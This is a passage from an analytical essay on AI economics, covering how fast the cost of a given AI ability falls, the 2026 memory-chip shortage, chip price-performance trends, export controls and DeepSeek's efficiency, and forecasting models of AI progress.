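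They kept only models that beat every earlier model on score or price, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would ignore the rest. Then they repeated the regression with open-weight models alone. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any company with enough chips can offer it, and competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it. Finally, they divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, assuming that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43.

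| Benchmark | All models (90% interval) | Open-weight models (90% interval) | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | |

Their estimate that algorithms make a given result about three times cheaper each year comes from this calculation. The estimate doesn't depend much on the hardware figure. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, and dividing by 1.49 instead gives 3.1 for both benchmarks. The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved.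 The threefold gain therefore describes the best open-weight models, and the typical one improved far less.

"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware and profit margins, including distillation and better training data, so the estimate can't show whether developers saved money by inventing new methods or by copying a larger model.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate a higher figure for training efficiency, with algorithmic gains of about sixfold a year. That is about twice the rate implied by the older estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. The sixfold and threefold figures can be reconciled. When developers balance the size of a model against the amount of training text, the compute to run it grows roughly with the square root of the compute to train it. A sixfold saving in training compute then reduces the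 compute needed per token by a factor of only about 2.4. Shorter answers and better software for serving users could account for the rest of the threefold gain.

### Why new abilities get cheaper fastest

Gundlach and colleagues also divided models into bands by GPQA score and fitted a trend to the cheapest models in each. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.43, algorithms and margins together contributed only about 1.2 in the lowest band.

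Roodman and Bye found a similar difference depending on how long ago a model first reached a score. The cost of achieving a score falls 66% per quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, and 32% per quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The two findings may reflect the same pattern, because models had reached the low GPQA scores well before April 2024 and reached the highest ones only during the study.

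Overall progress in chips and algorithms can't produce this pattern by itself, because it would make old and new abilities cheaper at the same rate in any given year. Under the incentive explanation, new abilities get cheaper faster because developers work hardest on them, knowing that many customers would pay for a cheaper version. But falling profit margins would look much the same in the data. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until its rivals offer it too.

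Open-weight models help test how much shrinking margins contributed to the fall in prices. On GPQA's science questions, including proprietary models raises the yearly fall from 4.6-fold to 5.3-fold, so shrinking margins would account for a factor of about 1.15. On AIME's mathematics questions, the factor would be 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, margins would then explain about 9% of the fall for GPQA and 37% for AIME, but the intervals in the table overlap so much that the true shares could be quite different. Even among open-weight models, prices fell faster for high scores than for low ones, so margins are probably not the main reason for that pattern.

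Shrinking profit margins explain some of the steepest price cuts. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, notes that DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens for R1 in early 2025, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. R1 may simply have cost less to run, so Du's conclusion that the high price of reasoning reflected market power is too strong. Even so, OpenAI could hardly have kept charging 27 times as much for long.

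Roodman and Bye's leading example raises the same problem. They estimate that a reasoning model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. They call the model o3, but the one released that day was o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. But on 30 July 2026, soon after releasing Luna, OpenAI cut its price by 80%, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. If the 0.04 cents reflects the new price, the fall was only 145-fold before the cut. The investor Tunguz wrote that the cut was either an attempt to win customers or a fundamental breakthrough in cost, and outsiders can't tell which. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected more broadly that AI companies lose money, so their investors are subsidizing prices. Those subsidies would exaggerate the trend only if they were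 growing.

Tuning to benchmarks could also make new abilities seem to get cheaper quickly. Once a test becomes popular, its questions leak into training data and developers train models on similar ones, so a small model can match a large model's score without matching its ability. To gauge the possible effect, Zhu dropped the benchmarks that showed signs of leaked questions. The models' ranking barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in price changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the main estimate of 0.73.

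The price trend can change even if the ranking of models stays the same, because the trend also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a leaked test and 50, 52 and 54 on a clean one. The order is the same, but on the clean test the best model offers much less extra quality for its price.

The first price is also often high because the first developer to reach a new score has usually spent without trying to economise, so the price history starts from an unusually wasteful run. Developers can quickly remove the worst of the waste without new research. They can then distil the large model, which also brings early savings and is an input explanation for the fall in price.

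The price data show that costs fall unusually fast just after a demonstration, and the open-weight models suggest that most of this fall comes from technical improvements. This is much weaker evidence that the demonstration attracted research, because distillation and removing waste would produce the same decline.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known example of a wasteful first run comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-4o solved only 5%.

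OpenAI let the puzzles' organisers test an unreleased version of o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles the organisers had kept private. For each puzzle, it produced 1,024 samples totalling about 57 million tokens.

Published costs for this run differ because o3 had no price at the time. Gundlach and colleagues cite about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the cost using the prices of o1-pro, the most expensive model in Du's data. In December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 per puzzle, the figure used here. OpenAI's own cost may have been much lower.

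In December 2025 the organisers announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had done slightly better than the o3 preview at $11.64 per puzzle. The cost had fallen about 390-fold in a year, far faster than any of the general estimates except the top of Epoch's range. However, the o3 preview had also scored 75.7% for about $27 per puzzle, using only 6 samples each. Spending roughly $4,500 more per puzzle had raised its score by 12 percentage points. From the cheaper run to GPT-5.2 Pro, the cost fell only 2.3-fold, although the score also rose by about 15 points. Both comparisons are fair, but the cost reductions they give differ by a factor of 170.

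ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so $5 is a natural threshold for practicality, even though nobody buys solved puzzles. o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times as much as a person. If that cost had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have taken about two years and eight months to reach $5. At 5-fold a year, it would have taken more than four years. GPT-5.2 Pro brought the cost down to $11.64 in one year. From there, reaching $5 would take about four months at 13-fold a year and six months at 5-fold.

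Cheap, specialized solutions already existed when o3 made headlines. A combination of small programs from ARC Prize's own contest could score 81% on a different private set of puzzles, under tight limits on computing. Contestants had written these programs only for the puzzles, whereas o3 was a general model, although OpenAI had included three-quarters of the public training puzzles in the preview's training. Getting a general model to solve the puzzles was expensive in 2024, but a forecaster interested only in the puzzles would have considered solving them nearly affordable.

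ARC Prize has since moved on to harder tasks. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* tests how systems adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments, and lists only those that cost less than $10,000 to run. The $456,000 run by o3 would not qualify. A price history based on such a leaderboard would begin after a demonstration had become fairly cheap, so it would miss the steepest part of the fall.

### Is inference a lasting burden?

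All the figures so far track the cost of a fixed ability, but Toby Ord thinks users will have to keep paying more for the newest abilities. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers, so the gains raise the cost of inference.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score in competition mathematics rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much compute. Developers who can't afford that have to let models think for longer, which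 users pay for.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch doubted the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and the slopes rest on only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In a smaller-scale study of reinforcement learning, one method improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one.

Epoch's main objection was that the number of tokens needed for a given ability falls over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Models are also learning to reason more concisely. Epoch estimated that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year,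 and no longer relied much on its March 2025 estimate, which had ignored the length of answers.

At those rates, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year and $500 to $2,000 in two. Epoch warned that the fall could slow, because below some size a model may be too small to do complicated work however well its developers train it.

Meanwhile, the cost of the best results has risen. According to Gundlach and colleagues, running a benchmark on the model with the record score became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, depending on the benchmark. The average cost of a run across all models stayed flat or rose. Some models cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, which is hard for a university group to afford. Zhu found that the price buyers paid per completed task had also stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token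 prices fell. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure if buyers mostly moved to newer models that use more tokens, rather than to the cheapest model that could do the same task.

A customer with a fixed budget feels both trends at once. Let *g* be the factor by which the cost of the best results rises each year, and *f* the factor by which a given ability gets cheaper. An ability that first appears a year from now will cost *g* times as much as today's best, and it will take another

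ln *g* ÷ ln *f* years

to come back down to today's price. If *g* is 3 and *f* is 10, that is about six months, so the customer gets a year of progress every 18 months. If *g* is 18 and *f* is 5, the extra wait is 22 months, and a year of progress takes nearly three years to arrive. Epoch is right that each ability becomes affordable, but the customer with a fixed budget also falls further behind the best models every year, which is close to what Ord feared.

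The measured effect of spending depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the record on GPQA improved about twice as fast as it would have if the cost of a run had stayed constant, but the records on AIME and SWE-bench Verified improved only 12 to 14% faster. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved models on these two tests without making them more expensive to run, which is some evidence against Ord's account of reinforcement learning.

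Prices per token for the best models haven't clearly fallen either. Du found that the prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models showed almost no trend. That is partly because Du counted only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens as flagships, which excludes any whose price fell below that. But Tunguz, who tracked companies' top models by name, found that the output price of Google's top model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations.

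### Catching up on a home computer

As AI abilities get cheaper, they also become available on computers that people own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that, on several measures, the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while proprietary models mostly had the highest scores.

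The lag in everyday use may be longer than a year, because models this small rely heavily on distillation and their benchmark scores may overstate their ability. Running them at home isn't necessarily cheaper. A graphics card that draws 450 watts and generates 50 tokens a second takes five and a half hours to generate a million tokens. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 38 cents, not counting the price of the card. A data centre can sell tokens from a small model for less because it serves many users at once. The main advantage of a home computer is that nobody else can raise the price, read the text or withdraw the model.

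### The $60 article today

In 2021 SoerenMind imagined a model that would cost $60 per 750 words (about 1,000 tokens), or $60,000 per million tokens. No widely used model has cost close to that much. Even GPT-4.5's output cost only two and a half times as much per token as GPT-3's.

Tunguz gives a price of $12 per million tokens for Google's flagship model in mid-2026. At that price, a 750-word article costs 1.2 cents, or about 13 cents if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The higher figure is still about 450 times less than SoerenMind's and far less than a good writer's fee. The same amount of text at GPT-3's quality cost 6 cents in 2021 and less than a hundredth of a cent by late 2024.

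SoerenMind expected the cost to come from the size of the model, but it has come from the number of tokens. At $12 per million, $60 buys 5 million tokens. That is far more than it takes to write a short article, but the o3 preview used more than ten times as many on a single puzzle. An AI system that researched an article at length, wrote several drafts and checked each claim could still cost $60.

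For ordinary articles, the model's price has become a small part of the total cost. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the useful measure is the cost of finished work, including failed attempts and the time of the person who approves the result. The reader expected that cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If an editor who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the 13-cent article, the total is $10.13. Making the model 13 times cheaper would save another 12 cents.

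## Does heavy demand make AI hardware cheaper or dearer?

The price of a given AI ability has fallen mostly because developers learned to provide it with less computing. The computing itself got cheaper more slowly. In 2026, the memory it depends on became several times more expensive because AI companies wanted so much of it. Heavy demand can also lead to cheaper hardware, but that takes longer.

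Chip makers can't expand quickly because a new factory takes years to build. Even a gigawatt data centre to house the chips takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Supply is therefore nearly fixed for a year or two, and a surge in demand mostly raises prices at first. New factories and designs could lower them later.

Suppose buyers want 100 million memory chips a month at $10 each, and a fourfold rise in price would halve the number they want. Then an AI boom doubles demand, so that buyers would take 200 million at $10, but the factories can make only 110 million. The price rises until buyers want no more than that:

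$10 × (200 ÷ 110)² = $33

The makers' revenue grows 3.6-fold, though they sell only 10% more chips. Two years later, new factories have doubled capacity to 220 million chips. The price falls to $8.26, less than before the boom, if demand hasn't grown further, but stays at $33 if demand has doubled again. The makers would not have built so many factories if the lower price didn't cover their costs, so it helps if experience has made each chip cheaper to produce.

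### The memory shortage of 2026

Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports figures on DRAM, a computer's working memory, from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Makers' DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%, but that increase is from the previous quarter rather than the previous year.

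Counterpoint had expected DRAM output to grow about 24% in 2026, according to SemiMedia. If shipments grew by that much over the year, the average price per bit rose about 3.8-fold. Some of this increase could come from customers choosing more expensive kinds of memory. But the contract price of one standard 16-gigabit chip also rose, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, became more expensive too. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose about 400% in a year and shipments 14%, so the average price per bit rose about 4.4-fold.

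GamesBeat (2026) reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside AI processors, was lower in the second quarter than a year before. Revenue from HBM nearly doubled by the third quarter, but revenue from the standard memory in servers and PCs rose about 500%.

AI still caused much of that increase. AI agents do more of their work on ordinary processors than chatbots do, and Counterpoint found that AI data centres had gone from four GPUs per ordinary processor to two. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) points out that HBM also takes factory space from standard memory. Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, has said that each bit of HBM uses about three times as much silicon as a bit of standard memory. At that ratio, a maker that moves 10% of its silicon to HBM produces nearly 7% fewer bits in total.

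The companies that assemble AI servers passed the increase on, sometimes after customers had signed contracts. Faisal (2026), in *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*, relays a Financial Times report that the four firms had asked for up to 45% more than the contract price. Prices had risen by at least 20 to 30% for GPU servers and had at least tripled for servers built around ordinary processors. XTX Markets, a trading firm, had agreed a fixed price of $549 million with Dell and paid another $5 million to guarantee it. When Dell then asked for a further $62 million to $70 million, XTX sued, though most other customers seem to have paid the increases they were asked for.

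Renting computing power costs more too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Amazon raised its GPU prices by 20%.

Phone and PC makers were less able to pay. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments both fell about 20%. Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the quarter, but its phone and network division lost money. Some manufacturers put less memory in each device, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026).

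Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. AI companies could keep expanding while memory output grew by only about 25% a year because newer chips do more with each bit of memory and memory makers gave servers priority over phones and PCs. Laptop buyers therefore bore part of the cost of the AI boom.

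### When will the new factories open?

High prices have led to enormous investment plans. In June 2026 the Korean memory maker SK Hynix said it would spend about $710 billion at three sites over the coming decades and finish its Yongin factory cluster 12 years ahead of schedule. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) also reports that the company did not expect even this to meet demand. In July, *Samsung And SK Hynix Launch Huge $518 Billion Chip Plant Expansion* (Killian, 2026) described plans by the two companies in cooperation with the Korean government. In August SK Hynix committed $38.1 billion to two new plants, according to *SK Hynix pledges $38 billion* (Dent, 2026). Adding these sums together would probably count some of the spending twice.

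New memory factories won't do much to lower prices before 2028. Counterpoint expects the main ones to start production that year and prices to stay high throughout 2027, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix expect shortages to last for years, partly because manufacturing has become more complicated, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026).

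Prices are already rising more slowly, though for other reasons. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports a forecast from TrendForce, another research firm, that DRAM contract prices will rise 15 to 20% in the last quarter of 2026. Long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half the volume, and phone and PC makers can't afford much higher prices.

More memory won't be enough if AI companies can't attach it to processors, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) counts six new plants for packaging and related parts. Three are due in 2029, and SK Hynix has delayed its own by a year.

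Even after the factories open, memory may not get cheaper as fast as it once did. For decades, engineers lowered the cost of a bit by fitting more bits on each piece of silicon. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* explains that this has slowed greatly because each memory cell now holds such a weak signal that small variations cause errors. Prices therefore depend more on the number of factories. Extra demand can pay for more factories, but it is less certain to produce a solution to the weak signal.

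### Has the boom made chips improve faster?

Processors have a better record than memory. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing power each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs.

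Estimates for earlier years are mostly lower. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, it doubled about every two years, though that figure was less certain. Rahman (2024) found that performance per dollar improved by around 30% a year. Epoch also compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but does about 200 times as much computing, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher, which is also an increase of 49% a year over the nine years.

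| Comparison | Period | Rise in performance per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs | 2006 to 2021 | 33% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, GPUs used for AI | 2006 to 2021 | 40% (95% interval 25 to 57%) |
| Rahman | up to 2024 | about 30% |
| Epoch AI, P100 to GB300 | 2016 to 2025 | 49% |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip sold | 2023 to 2025 | 49% (90% interval 36 to 66%) |

The recent rate is above the two lowest estimates even at the bottom of its interval, but this is weak evidence of a speed-up because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out most of the gain from matrix units and shorter numbers. Their figure for AI chips overlaps widely with the recent one. The P100 comparison, which uses the same measure of performance as the recent estimate, shows no acceleration. By Epoch's figures, the H100 of early 2023 gave about 13 times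 as much performance per dollar as the P100. That is a rise of about 44% a year, and it came before most of the boom's money arrived.

The interval also understates the uncertainty, because with a single burst in less than three years, the result depends on how one fits the trend line. Using only the first and last quarters gives a rise of 40% a year. This evidence does not clearly show that the boom has made chips improve faster.

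The demand that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has hardly had time to make AI hardware cheaper through new chip designs. A new chip takes two or three years to develop, so Nvidia's engineers had probably started on Blackwell, announced in March 2024, before ChatGPT appeared. Chips whose design began during the boom are only now reaching customers.

High demand may also have hidden some technical progress by letting Nvidia charge more. Stanciuc puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, so a GPU sold for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to supply. At a 50% margin it would sell for $20,000, and performance per dollar would double without any change to the chip. According to Epoch, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, partly because Google pays only what its suppliers charge for the chip, with no markup of its own.

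A chip can sell in large numbers without getting much cheaper. Epoch estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, although Nvidia sold millions of H100s and closely related H200s in that time. If experience made the chips cheaper to produce, most of the saving did not reach buyers. They got more for their money mainly by moving to the next generation.

Epoch's series covers the chip or module, not the server, and it ends just before most of the rise in memory prices. If memory makes a server 25% more expensive, a 49% improvement in the chips gives the buyer only 19% more computing per dollar. For some buyers in 2026, higher memory prices probably cancelled most of a normal year's progress.

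### Did export controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

If heavy demand makes chips scarce, the theory of induced innovation predicts more research on how to do without them. American export controls come close to an experimental test of this prediction. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with links less than half as fast, and sold it in China until stricter rules stopped the sales a year later.

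DeepSeek trained its V3 model, on which it later built R1, on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the chips constantly send tokens to experts on other machines. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each GPU for communication, and scheduled most transfers to run during other calculations. These measures made up for the H800's slower communication between chips, a result of the export rules.

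Meta's Llama 3.1, from the same year, shows how much they achieved. Meta trained its largest version on unrestricted H100s. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token of text, which allows a comparison:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
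| GPU-hours of main training | 2.7 million | 30.8 million |
| Operations per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

DeepSeek got about as much arithmetic out of each hour on chips with slow links as Meta did on normal ones. It had some help from training with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's top speed and which Meta did not use for training. Its engineers therefore made up for the slow links, but they didn't go far beyond what others could do with better chips. V3 took an eleventh of the GPU-hours that Meta's model did because it uses an eleventh as many parameters per token. Researchers at Google had published large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, when they had no shortage of chips.

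The export rules explain less well why DeepSeek developed an attention method that compresses the keys and values a model stores for earlier text. The method reduced the memory needed to store them by 93% compared with the company's previous model, but the H800 has as much memory as the H100. Serving long texts was expensive, so every developer had a reason to reduce this memory use, and Google's researchers had already worked on sharing keys and values for the same purpose.

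In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's V3 was about as cheap as the existing trend predicted. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had an interest in playing down its achievement, but the comparison with Llama gives his claim some support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

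Nobody has a good count of innovations at laboratories with and without enough chips. DeepSeek publishes its methods and most of the leading American companies don't, so a count of papers would favour DeepSeek. A shortage of chips also makes research harder, since some methods show their value only in large experiments. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed models. The controls probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on, as high energy prices did for the makers of air conditioners, but there is little sign that the controls increased total innovation.

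The memory shortage is too recent to have led to much research. TurboQuant, a Google method that stores keys and values in about 3 bits per number with little or no loss of quality, got a lot of attention in March 2026, when memory prices were soaring. But Amir Zandieh and colleagues had posted the paper in April 2025, before prices began to rise steeply. The shortage's main effect so far may be to make people adopt such methods sooner.

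Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Better software or new chips with faster memory could account for that gain. But the largest buyers are not using less memory. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM per CPU, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

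### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency often relieves a hardware shortage more slowly than it could, because people use the savings to do more computing instead of buying less hardware. This is called the rebound effect. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes.

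Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly buyers respond. If the price of computing falls by a factor of *f*, and *ε* is again the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%, then

use grows by a factor of *f*^*ε*

spending changes by a factor of *f*^(*ε* − 1)

Suppose the price halves. If *ε* is 0.5, people use 41% more computing and spend 29% less on it. If *ε* is 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. Spending rises whenever *ε* is greater than 1.

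Epoch's figures seem to put AI computing well above that line. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold, which gives an *ε* of about 2.3. But this calculation assumes that buyers responded only to price, and they clearly did not. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending on the chips in Epoch's data rose about sevenfold, while the computing a dollar bought rose only 6%. Cheaper chips had almost nothing to do with that surge, which came after companies had seen from ChatGPT that language models could attract enormous numbers of users.

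More efficient methods also lower users' bills, and they may have mattered more than cheaper chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold in the same year, a company that spends four times as much could do 40 times as much of last year's work. In practice, it also trains larger models and takes on harder tasks. Nobody has separated the demand created by lower costs from the demand created by better models, so the size of the rebound in AI is unknown. But the leading companies clearly have not used greater efficiency to cut their total spending.

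The rebound in demand therefore works against the price drop that new factories should bring. In the memory chip example, capacity doubled but the price stayed at $33 because demand had doubled too. If more efficient models lead companies to run many more agents, memory could remain expensive after 2028 even if every factory opens on time.

The memory shortage could also turn into another glut. Memory makers had a glut as recently as 2023, and Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, describes the shortage that followed as in some ways a classic reversal. A finished factory usually keeps running through a slump, because its owner has already paid for the building and machines. If AI companies cut their spending as the new plants open in 2028 and 2029, the makers would have to sell the extra memory for whatever phone and PC buyers would pay.

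## What follows for forecasts of AI?

If an impressive but expensive AI system attracts money and research, later progress should speed up. This feedback is central to later forecasting models but was missing from early ones.

### How forecasters modelled the feedback

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when AI might transform the economy. Her method, known as "biological anchors", used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, based on trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. She set these trends in advance, so in her model a breakthrough in 2024 would not have changed spending in 2026.

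Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The table compares her assumptions with later estimates by Epoch AI. The estimate for algorithms comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| | Cotra's assumption, 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | up 32% a year | up 49% a year since 2023 |
| Compute needed for a given result | down 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year | down about sixfold a year |
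| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then up 1.4-fold a year | up 3.5-fold a year |

Her assumption about chips was fairly close, but algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Over six years, a 1.4-fold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 8, and a sixfold gain to about 47,000. The comparison is loose, because she was estimating progress towards a system nobody had built, while the sixfold figure comes from existing models.

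Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a "compute-centric" model in 2023 that includes the feedback. He multiplied the compute a developer uses by the quality of its software to get "effective compute". As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks that people do, including some in chip design and AI research, which speeds up both fields. Investors also increase spending faster once AI becomes useful enough. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

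Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model covers the whole economy. In the model, automation raises output, and investors put some of the extra output into chips, data centres and research as long as the returns justify it. With its default settings, the model implied that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Actual investment was in the hundreds of billions.

The gap is unsurprising, because investors in the basic version of GATE already know how much work AI will be able to do, so they learn nothing from a demonstration. A demonstration has no effect in Cotra's model either, because spending can't respond to it. Investors change their plans after seeing what AI can do only in Davidson's model. Real investors did much the same when spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold in the five quarters after ChatGPT's release.

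### How much does extra research speed up chips?

Davidson's model and GATE share an equation for research that economists also use for other technologies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, use a version of it that, with a constant added, reads

d*A* ÷ d*t* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 + φ)

Here *A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and d*A* ÷ d*t* is how much it improves per year. *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. It is negative when each percentage improvement takes more work than the last.

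The long-run effect of research depends on the ratio of the two exponents:

*r* = λ ÷ (−φ)

If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, the technology eventually grows *r* times as fast.

The standard evidence on chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort therefore doubled about 4.2 times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which puts *r* at about 5.

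With an *r* of 5, researchers have to double in number every ten years for chips to keep doubling every two. Now suppose that a surge of interest in AI doubles the number of chip researchers overnight, after which it grows at the old rate. If λ is 1, the next doubling takes one year instead of two. After *t* years, chips are better than they would otherwise have been by a factor of

(2 − 2^(−*t* ÷ 10))⁵

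The factor is 1.8 after two years and 3.6 after five. It approaches 32 in the very long run, but progress slows towards its old rate as the easier improvements run out.

The history of Moore's law isn't enough to estimate λ, however, and the short-run answer depends on it. If λ is 0.5, *r* can still be 5, but the next doubling takes 1.4 years and the five-year gain is only 1.9-fold. Doubling the budget also buys less than twice the research if salaries rise. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers. If a boom doubles spending and raises salaries by 25%, effort rises by only 60%. Customers also wait two or three years for the new designs.

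Returns to research are much lower in software. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. Doubling the research would eventually make software about 1.8 to 2.5 times as efficient, compared with 32 times for chips. At an *r* of 1.3, a lasting sixfold yearly gain in AI algorithms would require research effort to grow about fourfold a year. AI companies can hardly quadruple their staff every year, but some have increased their spending on computing that fast, and the experiments that use much of that computing probably count as research effort too.

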